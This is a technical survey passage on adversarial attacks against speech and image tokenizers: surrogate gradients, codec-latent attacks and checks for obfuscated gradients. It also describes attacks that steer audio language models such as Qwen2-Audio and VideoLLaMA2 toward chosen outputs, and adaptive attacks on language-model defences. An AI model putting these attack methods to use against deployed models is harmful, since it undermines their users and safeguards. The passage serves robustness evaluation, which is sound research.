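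*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* also introduces a tokenizer, ROSETok, whose encoder is trained to match Whisper's embeddings of clean speech even when its input is noisy. ROSETok scored 62.4 under T-SemAttack, and 77.9 after further training on attacked recordings. The attack used the same four branches as before, so these scores do not measure how well ROSETok would withstand an attack on its own encoder.

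### Measuring the distance before or after quantization

An attacker who wants to change the tokens could also measure the distance between the quantized vectors, since those are what the later layers receive. Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared the distance before quantization, $\lVert h(x+\delta) - h(x) \rVert$, with the distance after it, $\lVert q(x+\delta) - q(x) \rVert$, in attacks on image tokenizers. The second requires a straight-through estimator. Both attacks ran for 100 steps of APGD on Imagenette. The table gives the remaining accuracy in percent, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

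| System and bound | Distance before quantization | Distance after quantization |
|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP-S, 2/255 | 70.7 | 76.1 |
| FuseLIP-S, 4/255 | 37.8 | 50.2 |
| FuseLIP-S, 8/255 | 16.1 | 21.7 |
| FuseLIP-B, 2/255 | 70.5 | 77.2 |
| FuseLIP-B, 4/255 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| FuseLIP-B, 8/255 | 20.1 | 22.2 |

Using the distance before quantization as the loss gave a stronger attack than using the distance after it in all six cases. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute this to the loss values, which APGD uses to choose which perturbation to keep and when to shorten its steps. The distance after quantization changes only when a token changes, so the loss can show no progress even while the embedding moves steadily toward the boundary where the token would change.

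This is plausible, but the gradients differ as well. For squared distances they are

$$2J_E^{\top}\big(h(x+\delta) - h(x)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad 2J_E^{\top}\big(q(x+\delta) - q(x)\big).$$

The two gradients contain the same encoder derivatives, multiplied by different differences. In every position where the token has not yet changed, $q(x+\delta) = q(x)$, so the second gradient is zero. In the toy case, when the embedding starts at 0.35, the first loss has a gradient that raises it, while the second has no gradient until the embedding is past 0.5. The distance after quantization therefore does not help the attacker change a position's token for the first time.

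The published numbers are not enough to separate the two causes. An evaluator could separate them by taking each step with the gradient of the first loss but having APGD select perturbations by the value of the second. The selection would be the cause if accuracy stayed near 50% at 4/255, and the missing gradients would be the cause if it fell to about 38%.

### Codec latents as a search space

Some attacks also perturb continuous codec embeddings but do not target a tokenizer. In CodecAttack, Roh and colleagues encode a recording with EnCodec, add a perturbation to the resulting embeddings $z$, skip the RVQ stage and decode the sum to a waveform. They then give this waveform to an audio language model and optimize the perturbation with that model's loss. EnCodec only generates the waveform and is not part of the attacked system.

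The gradient therefore passes through a different half of the codec. With $J_D$ for the decoder's derivatives, $\delta_z$ for the perturbation in the codec's latent space and $\hat x$ for the decoded waveform, it is

$$\nabla_{\delta_z} L = J_D^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat x} L ,$$

whereas an attack on a tokenizer's embeddings uses $J_E^{\top}$. The attacker sets $z + \delta_z$ freely within a bound, which makes sense only in relation to the scale of the codec's latents. In a tokenizer attack, the embedding is the result of a change to the waveform, and many embeddings are out of reach.

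CodecAttack takes 1,000 steps. During the first 300, the model receives the decoded waveform directly. After that, every second step compresses the waveform with Opus at a random bitrate before the model receives it. The backward pass treats Opus as the identity, which is the only surrogate in the attack. On Qwen2-Audio, CodecAttack produced the chosen output in 80% of cases after compression at 64 kbps. An attack on the waveform with the same training and a similar signal-to-noise ratio succeeded in 24%. Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to EnCodec's decoder, which puts most of the perturbation's energy below 4 kHz, where Opus preserves the signal best.

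Bhattacharya, Krishnamurthy and Rattani (2026), in *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks*, use DAC in the same role. They train a network to perturb DAC's embeddings in one pass, taking less than 7 milliseconds per recording. Against sound classifiers and a speaker-verification system, the attack produced the chosen output in 77.65% to 99.80% of cases, depending on the task. Ordinary PGD did far worse on three of the four tasks, but it ran for only 10 steps with a waveform bound of 0.01, while the network's perturbation was bounded only in DAC's latent space.

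Bhattacharya and colleagues describe their method as overcoming the non-differentiability of discrete codebooks, which is true only in the sense that no codebook lies between the perturbation and the classifier. If the attacked model had its own speech tokenizer, both attacks would still need a surrogate for that tokenizer's lookup. Choosing $z + \delta_z$ inside a particular cell would not solve the problem even if the model used the same codec, because re-encoding the decoded waveform might not return the same embedding.

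### An exact gradient for a substitute loss

An attack on the embeddings takes less computation than an attack on the full model because it stops at the encoder. Compared with an attack that backpropagates through all 7 billion parameters of Qwen2-Audio, the one by Ziv and colleagues needed half the memory and ran 3.7 times as fast. This matters most when a developer trains a tokenizer on attacked examples, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did with the push objective. Their training took 1.17 seconds per example, compared with 2.56 for end-to-end training. T-SemAttack is still slow, at almost 22 seconds of computation per second of audio on one graphics card, partly because it has to run several encoders.

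The gradient also has no surrogate bias, but the objective can introduce error because the loss may have little to do with the model's behaviour.

The table of Bhagwatkar and colleagues' results shows how much this can matter. It compares the push objective with end-to-end attacks at a bound of 4/255, again as remaining accuracy in percent. In the last three rows, a language model answers questions about images.

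| System and test | No attack | Push before the codebook | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniTok, Imagenette | 99.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| UniTok, ImageNet | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FuseLIP-B, Imagenette | 93.6 | 37.6 | 0.0 |
| UniTok with language model, VQAv2 | 73.2 | 38.1 | 8.5 |
| UniTok with language model, OK-VQA | 59.6 | 24.9 | 0.8 |
| UniTok with language model, GQA | 68.0 | 41.8 | 10.0 |

The end-to-end attacks were ensembles and the push ran for only 100 steps, which explains part of the gap. In a separate comparison where both ran for 100 steps, the push often came close to the end-to-end attack on classifiers and fell behind mainly at small perturbation bounds.

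The perturbation bound probably doesn't explain the gap between the embedding attack and the end-to-end attack on the question-answering tests. Even when Bhagwatkar and colleagues raised the bound for the embedding attack to 16/255, accuracy fell only to 30.6%, 21.8% and 37.0%. The language model can probably guess many answers from the question alone, so scrambling the image cannot reduce accuracy to zero, whereas an end-to-end attack can steer the model toward a wrong answer. A speech model transcribing a recording has no written question to guess from, so the embedding attack should come closer to an end-to-end attack there. It would still be of little use for making the model produce a chosen response.

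On audio models without a codebook, an encoder loss can also outperform the language model's own loss. In *SoundBreak*, Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained one shared perturbation for many recordings and tested it on VideoLLaMA2, a model that takes video, sound and text. Minimizing the cosine similarity at the audio encoder flipped 89.12% of correct answers on one question-answering dataset, while attacking the language model's loss flipped 10.27%. The true gradient was available for both losses, so surrogate bias cannot explain the difference. The encoder loss may have been much easier to optimize because a shared perturbation has to work for every question, and only the language model's loss depends on the question.

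In the same experiments, the encoder perturbation transferred poorly to a dataset of questions about music. It flipped only 12.92% of answers, while training it directly on that dataset raised the figure to 89.07%. Hussain and colleagues also found limited transfer between models and between encoders. T-SemAttack transferred better, perhaps because it optimized against four kinds of representation at once. CodecAttack, which uses the loss of a single language model, did not transfer between the three models tested.

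An evaluator with access to the language model could restore the missing information without a surrogate for the lookup. For each frame, the evaluator would find the codeword across the nearest cell boundary, swap in its token and run the language model to check whether the loss falls. The margin loss would then move the waveform toward the swaps that help. In the toy case, one swap lowers the loss from 1 to 0.2, and the margin loss then has a gradient of $-2$, in the right direction. For a 15-second recording in GLM-4-Voice, one round of single swaps would take about 188 forward passes, one per token. Testing tokens one at a time would miss combinations that help only together, and it may be impossible to produce all the useful swaps within the perturbation bound.

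## Telling a weak gradient from a robust tokenizer

When an attack on a tokenizer fails, either the tokenizer is robust or the surrogate gradient sent the attack in a useless direction. The success rate is low in both cases, so it does not show which one occurred. Researchers had this problem with image classifiers years before speech tokenizers became common, and most of the checks come from that work.

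### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues use the term obfuscated gradients for defences whose design leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. They describe three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because of a non-differentiable step or numerical instability. Stochastic gradients vary because of randomness in the model, and vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations.

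A hard codebook lookup shatters the gradient. A surrogate can repair it, but Gumbel noise in the surrogate makes the gradient stochastic, and a soft residual chain can make it vanish or explode. An attack can therefore fail because of its surrogate, even if the tokenizer offers no protection.

Loughzali and colleagues found obfuscated gradients in defended image tokenizers. They retrained the encoder, the decoder or both, then used the AUC to measure how well a classifier could diagnose disease from the rebuilt images. The AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Against attacks that did not adapt to the defence, the AUC stayed between 0.858 and 0.996. A straight-through attack on the defended system reduced it to about 0 for every tokenizer with a learned codebook.

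Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that gradients are obfuscated:

- A one-step attack beats an iterative one.
- An attack without access to gradients beats one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds successful perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger perturbation bound does not raise the success rate.

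They warned that the list might not cover every case. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs. In one test, the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged its gradient over 25 noise draws, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the network without noise. Passing all five tests therefore does not show that a defence is robust.

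### Guidance on adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive evaluation. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues examined 13 defences and defeated them all, at least in part. Many evaluations had reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one. The researchers conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and advise starting with the simplest attack possible because its failures are easier to diagnose.

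One of the 13 defences behaves much like a tokenizer. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the loss has plateaus with sudden jumps between them. Ordinary PGD with 400 steps did not reliably improve the loss and seemed to find successful perturbations by chance. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image at each step. Accuracy fell from the 13.1% reported by the developers to 0% for one model, and from a reported 50.0% to 0.16% for another.

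Averaging the gradients of 20,000 shifted copies would fail on a codebook lookup. The defence's plateaus are not perfectly flat, so each shifted copy has a nonzero gradient. With a hard tokenizer, every gradient would be zero, and so would the average. An evaluator has to average differences in the loss instead.

Recent guidance mostly concerns language models and repeats the older lesson. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) argues that an evaluation is convincing only if it includes strong attackers who adapt to the defence and scale up their search. It judges evaluations of language-model defences to be worse in this respect than evaluations in adversarial machine learning were a decade earlier. *Position* (2025) adds that success has become harder to measure because someone has to judge the harm in a generated text. The same difficulty arises with a spoken chatbot's answers, though not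 with word error rate. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) recalls an older sanity check, that attacks with more compute should consistently do better. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports only results from attackers who know the defence, and names the one defence for which it lacked the resources to run an adaptive attack.

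The closest technical parallel is spiking neural networks, whose neurons output only 0 or 1 and therefore also need surrogate gradients. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven surrogates and found that the choice greatly affects an attack's success, although earlier work had found that it matters little in training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that attacking with the surrogate used in training can make a network look more robust than it is. It tries several surrogates on each input until one succeeds, and adds a gradient-free attack. The warning applies to speech tokenizers too, because released code often returns the straight-through gradient from training by default.

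### Loss and perturbation budget

The simplest check is to record the loss under the hard tokenizer throughout the attack. If the relaxed loss falls while the hard loss does not, the attack is exploiting blends that the real tokenizer never outputs. If the hard loss falls but the attack still fails, the gradient is working, and the perturbation bound may be too small. The loss may also be inconsistent in Tramèr and colleagues' sense, meaning that minimizing it does not guarantee that the attack succeeds.

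A flat hard loss can result from a weak gradient or a robust tokenizer. The loss can also stay flat during an attack that later succeeds. In the toy case, it stays at 1 until the embedding crosses 0.5, so it helps to also record the embedding's distance to the nearest cell wall.

Comparing two attacks can show whether a gradient is weak or the tokenizer is robust. For example, SoftVQ-PGD moved its loss much further than BPDA did, which suggests that BPDA's gradient was weak. Prescott and colleagues do not say whether they computed the plotted SoftVQ-PGD loss with the soft or the hard codec, so some of the difference may be an artifact of the relaxation. But the word error rates, which were measured on the hard codec, also show SoftVQ-PGD to be the stronger attack.

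Another check is to raise the perturbation bound until the attack should succeed on every input. With no bound at all, an attacker can replace the recording with a different one, so any remaining failure is due to the optimizer. Tramèr and colleagues studied one defence whose developers had tested it on images of handwritten digits with a bound of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn any image uniformly grey, yet the developers' attacks did not reduce accuracy to 0%. In the toy case, straight-through copying fails this check because it keeps lowering the embedding and never reaches token 1.

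Prescott and colleagues tested PGD and SoftVQ-PGD at five bounds and BPDA at three, up to 0.02. BPDA's word error rates rose with the bound but were still far below 100% for the neural codecs at 0.02, so the sweep stopped too early to test the optimizer. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* instead scaled a finished perturbation. HuBERT's word error rate was 59.05% at half strength, 157.74% at three quarters and 192.84% at full strength. The first two figures are lower bounds for attacks of those sizes, since a perturbation optimized at the smaller size would probably do more damage.

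### Simpler and gradient-free attacks

A gradient-free search tries changes to the input and keeps those that improve the loss. It needs only forward passes, so the codebook's zero derivative does not affect it. If such a search beats the surrogate attack within the same perturbation bound, the surrogate gradient is poor. Tramèr and colleagues cut the handwritten-digit defence's accuracy below 50% with a few thousand random perturbations per image, after stronger-looking attacks had failed.

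The opposite result is much weaker evidence, because one second of audio at 24 kHz has 24,000 values to adjust, and a random search may be too slow to find a good combination.

Transferring a perturbation from a model that is easier to attack takes less work. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated, appeared to keep 80% accuracy under its developers' gradient attack, but perturbations made for an adversarially trained model without the encoding reduced it to 67%. That gap alone showed that the gradient attack was weak. Tramèr and colleagues caution that transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so a failed one is little evidence of robustness.

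Prescott and colleagues' results show a similar sign of a weak gradient. Their ordinary PGD ignores the codec, so it amounts to a transfer attack from the recognizer alone. At a bound of 0.001, it gave Whisper a word error rate of 10.53% with EnCodec and 11.07% with DAC, both with six codebooks. BPDA took the codec into account and had five times the bound, but reached only 7.10% and 7.03%, respectively. BPDA ran on half as many recordings, but the confidence intervals do not overlap. This comparison needs no extra experiment, and it shows that BPDA's error rates cannot measure the codecs' robustness.

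### Agreement with finite differences

The most direct check compares the surrogate with the slope of the real system's loss. Write $F(\delta) = L(f(T(x+\delta)))$ for the loss with the hard tokenizer. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Adding random noise to the input and averaging gives a smooth function that does have a useful derivative:

$$F_\sigma(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[F(\delta + \sigma u)\big], \qquad \nabla F_\sigma(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_u\!\left[\frac{F(\delta+\sigma u) - F(\delta-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\,u\right].$$

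Here $u$ holds one standard normal random number for each audio sample, and $\sigma$ sets the noise size. The second formula contains only loss values, so it works for any tokenizer. With $M$ random draws, it takes $2M$ forward passes.

Estimating the whole gradient this way takes many forward passes. If the loss were linear and the surrogate perfect, the cosine similarity between the surrogate and the estimate would be about $\sqrt{M/(M+n)}$ for $M$ draws and a recording with $n$ samples. For one second at 24 kHz, 1,000 draws give a cosine of 0.2. Reaching 0.7 takes about 24,000 draws, or 48,000 forward passes.

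It is much cheaper to ask whether the surrogate predicts the measured changes. Let $s$ be the surrogate gradient at $\delta$. For each draw $u_i$, compute the measured slope $a_i$ and the predicted slope $b_i$, then correlate them:

$$a_i = \frac{F(\delta+\sigma u_i) - F(\delta-\sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}, \qquad b_i = s \cdot u_i, \qquad \hat\rho = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2 \,\sum_i b_i^2}} .$$

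With many draws, $\hat\rho$ has the same sign as the cosine between $s$ and $\nabla F_\sigma$ and is never larger in magnitude. A positive value means that a small step against $s$ lowers the smoothed loss. If the surrogate is unrelated to the true slope, $\hat\rho$ typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ draws, regardless of the recording's length. For 400 draws, which take 800 forward passes, this is 0.05. For PGD, the evaluator should use $\mathrm{sign}(s)$ in place of $s$, because $\mathrm{sign}(s)$ sets the direction of the step.

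Eight hundred forward passes still take more compute than a whole 100-step attack, which is equivalent to about 300 forward passes if a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass. A few recordings are enough, but the evaluator should repeat the check at several points along the attack, because a surrogate can work well at first and then get worse.

In the toy case, this check separates the good surrogates from the bad. With noise of size 0.2 on the embedding, the smoothed loss at $h = 0.3$ has a slope of $-0.97$. Soft assignment at temperature 1 gives $-0.12$, which has the same sign. Straight-through copying gives $+2$ and soft assignment at temperature 0.1 gives $+0.67$, so both fail because they have the wrong sign. With noise of size 0.05, only about one pair of evaluations in 16,000 includes a point beyond the wall, and almost every measured slope is zero. The noise has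 to be large enough to flip some tokens, but not so large that it averages over inputs the attack could never reach.

Prescott and colleagues report neither a gradient-free search nor a comparison with finite differences. They ran a random-noise control and tried different BPDA settings on 50 recordings, which did not change the overall pattern. Chen and colleagues use a hard forward pass in AudioHijack, which limits the relaxation gap but does not test the gradient's direction.

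### Why the token flip rate misleads

The token flip rate is the share of tokens that a perturbation changes. If it is zero, the later layers receive exactly the same input as before. A nonzero rate is a poor measure of harm, because a change to the nearest neighbouring codeword counts the same as a change to a distant one.

Loughzali and colleagues tested this with two attacks that need no diagnosis labels. Both push each embedding towards the nearest boundary of its cell. The capped attack gets no further reward once the token has flipped, while the uncapped attack keeps pushing. The table gives averages over chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin lesion images, with a perturbation bound of 2/255. The AUC is for a simple classifier that takes the chosen codewords as input. MedITok is a medical version of UniTok with the same architecture, and VQ-16 has a single learned codebook.

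| Tokenizer | AUC without attack | Tokens flipped, capped / uncapped | Embedding displacement, capped / uncapped | AUC, capped / uncapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedITok | 0.919 | 99.3% / 98.6% | 21.6 / 50.2 | 0.868 / 0.239 |
| UniTok | 0.907 | 99.0% / 99.0% | 11.3 / 22.8 | 0.886 / 0.721 |
| VQ-16 | 0.863 | 96.7% / 98.0% | 35.9 / 75.3 | 0.864 / 0.836 |
| FSQ | 0.855 | 96.5% / 80.6% | 1.66 / 1.82 | 0.764 / 0.769 |

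On MedITok, both attacks flipped about 99% of the tokens, but only the uncapped attack ruined the diagnosis. Loughzali and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from how far the embedding moves past the boundary, not from the flip itself. Since the classifier receives only codewords, moving the embedding farther can do more harm only if it lands in a more distant cell. The distance between the old and new codewords would therefore be a better measure of harm than the flip rate or the movement of the embedding.

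Displacement is not a reliable measure either. On VQ-16, the uncapped attack moved the embeddings twice as far as the capped one and still did little damage. One possible reason is that VQ-16 scales its embeddings to a fixed length before the lookup, but the attack measured its margin without that scaling. Some of the displacement may therefore be a change in length, which the lookup ignores.

On FSQ, by contrast, the capped attack flipped more tokens than the uncapped one, but the displacements and the damage were similar. FSQ was also the tokenizer on which the capped attack lowered the AUC most. It has only a few fixed levels, so even a move to the next level may change the codeword substantially, and pushing beyond the outermost level has no further effect. This could explain the pattern, but it is untested. At a bound of 8/255, the uncapped attack cut FSQ's AUC on retinal photographs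 from 0.954 to 0.491, a weakness that the average obscures. Each dataset had only 256 images and the study gives no confidence intervals, so the difference between 0.764 and 0.769 is not meaningful, but MedITok's collapse is far too large to be noise.

The same two attacks had similar effects on LLaVA-Med, a medical language model that receives images through MedITok. The table covers 99 questions about the image type or body part, all of which the model answered correctly without an attack.

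| Bound | Uncapped: flipped | Uncapped: correct answers | Capped: flipped | Capped: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 98.7% | 59% | 99.5% | 96% |
| 4/255 | 99.8% | 13% | 99.9% | 97% |
| 8/255 | 100.0% | 1% | 100.0% | 98% |

The flip rate is already near its maximum at the smallest bound, so it cannot explain why the uncapped attack becomes so much more harmful. Random noise at 8/255 flipped 74.6% of the tokens but left 98% of the answers correct.

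A low flip rate can be equally misleading. When Loughzali and colleagues directly attacked the diagnosis made from rebuilt images, they flipped only 43.7% of FSQ's tokens, yet the AUC fell to 0.000. An attack that targets the model's output can concentrate on the tokens that most affect it.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found the same mismatch within a single attack, which pushes embeddings away from their clean positions. Their tokenizer produces 128 tokens per image. At a bound of 4/255 on the larger FuseLIP model, successful attacks changed 127.0 tokens on average and failed attacks changed 126.0. At 2/255 on the smaller model, successful attacks changed 124.5 on average and failed attacks changed 76.8. The flip rate had some predictive value in that case, but even the failed attacks changed more than half the tokens.

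### From images to speech

The argument applies fairly directly to a codec in front of a speech recognizer, because the decoder receives codewords and nearby codewords should give similar sound. Residual quantizers make the flip rate even less informative, since a flip in the last codebook counts as much as one in the first. In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, the random noise that changed 56.12% of S3Tokenizer's tokens left HuBERT with a word error rate of only 9.83%, which hints that many flips in speech are harmless. But the tokens and the transcriptions come from different models, so this does not show that the changed tokens were harmless.

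On the index path, the language model receives only the integer. A flip from token $k$ to token $j$ changes the loss by roughly $g \cdot (E_j - E_k)$, the difference between their scores, which does not depend directly on the distance between the two codewords. For the image results to carry over, neighbouring codewords must have similar rows in the embedding table, or the language model must respond to them similarly for some other reason.

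Training could give two neighbouring codewords similar rows if they stand for the same sound and occur in the same contexts. But SpeechGPT's rows began as random numbers, so those for rare tokens may have changed too little to become similar. SpeechGPT also merges repeated units, so a single flip can shift all the later positions, and a position-by-position flip rate could count that shift as many separate changes. An edit distance would be more appropriate because it counts insertions and deletions as well as replacements.

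An evaluator can test whether the flip rate is misleading without running an attack. The test would replace a fixed share of the tokens in ordinary recordings with their nearest neighbours in the codebook, measure the language model's loss, and repeat with randomly chosen replacements. If the neighbours raise the loss much less than the random replacements do, the flip rate is as misleading for that model as it was for MedITok. If both raise it equally, codebook distance doesn't affect the loss, and the number of flips may be a reasonable measure.

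### A fair comparison of surrogates

*Attacking the Spike* isolates the effect of the surrogate gradient by changing only the surrogate in the backward pass, while keeping the model's forward pass and the APGD attack fixed. A tokenizer comparison should also keep the exact derivatives of the encoder and any decoder. The effect of a surrogate that needs a soft forward pass can't be fully isolated this way, because the soft pass also changes the loss that the attack optimizes, but the surrogate can still be compared as part of a complete attack.

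All surrogates need the same perturbation bound and objective. If one attack minimizes the language model's loss and another moves embeddings, a difference in success may come from the objective rather than the gradient.

Attacks that run for the same number of steps can use different amounts of compute. Prescott and colleagues ran every attack for 100 steps with the same step size, but BPDA averaged eight noisy forward passes at each step and SoftVQ-PGD did not. A comparison should report the number of forward and backward passes and run each attack until more steps stop helping. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is not more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

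Tuning can matter as much as the choice of surrogate. Soft assignment and Gumbel-softmax have a temperature whose best value differs between codebooks, while straight-through copying has none. Each surrogate should get the same number of tuning runs, on recordings not used in the final test. Prescott and colleagues used a single untuned schedule, which may have disadvantaged SoftVQ-PGD on some codecs.

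Finally, every perturbation has to be tested on the same hard tokenizer, and the same rule has to decide which step's perturbation to keep. Keeping the best result on the hard tokenizer for one surrogate and the last result for another would favour the first for reasons unrelated to its gradient. If the goal is to measure the tokenizer's robustness rather than rank the surrogates, the evaluation should use the best attack on each input, as Athalye and colleagues advise. Two surrogates that each succeed on 50% of recordings could together succeed on anything from 50% to 100%, so the combined figure can give a tighter upper bound on the tokenizer's robustness.
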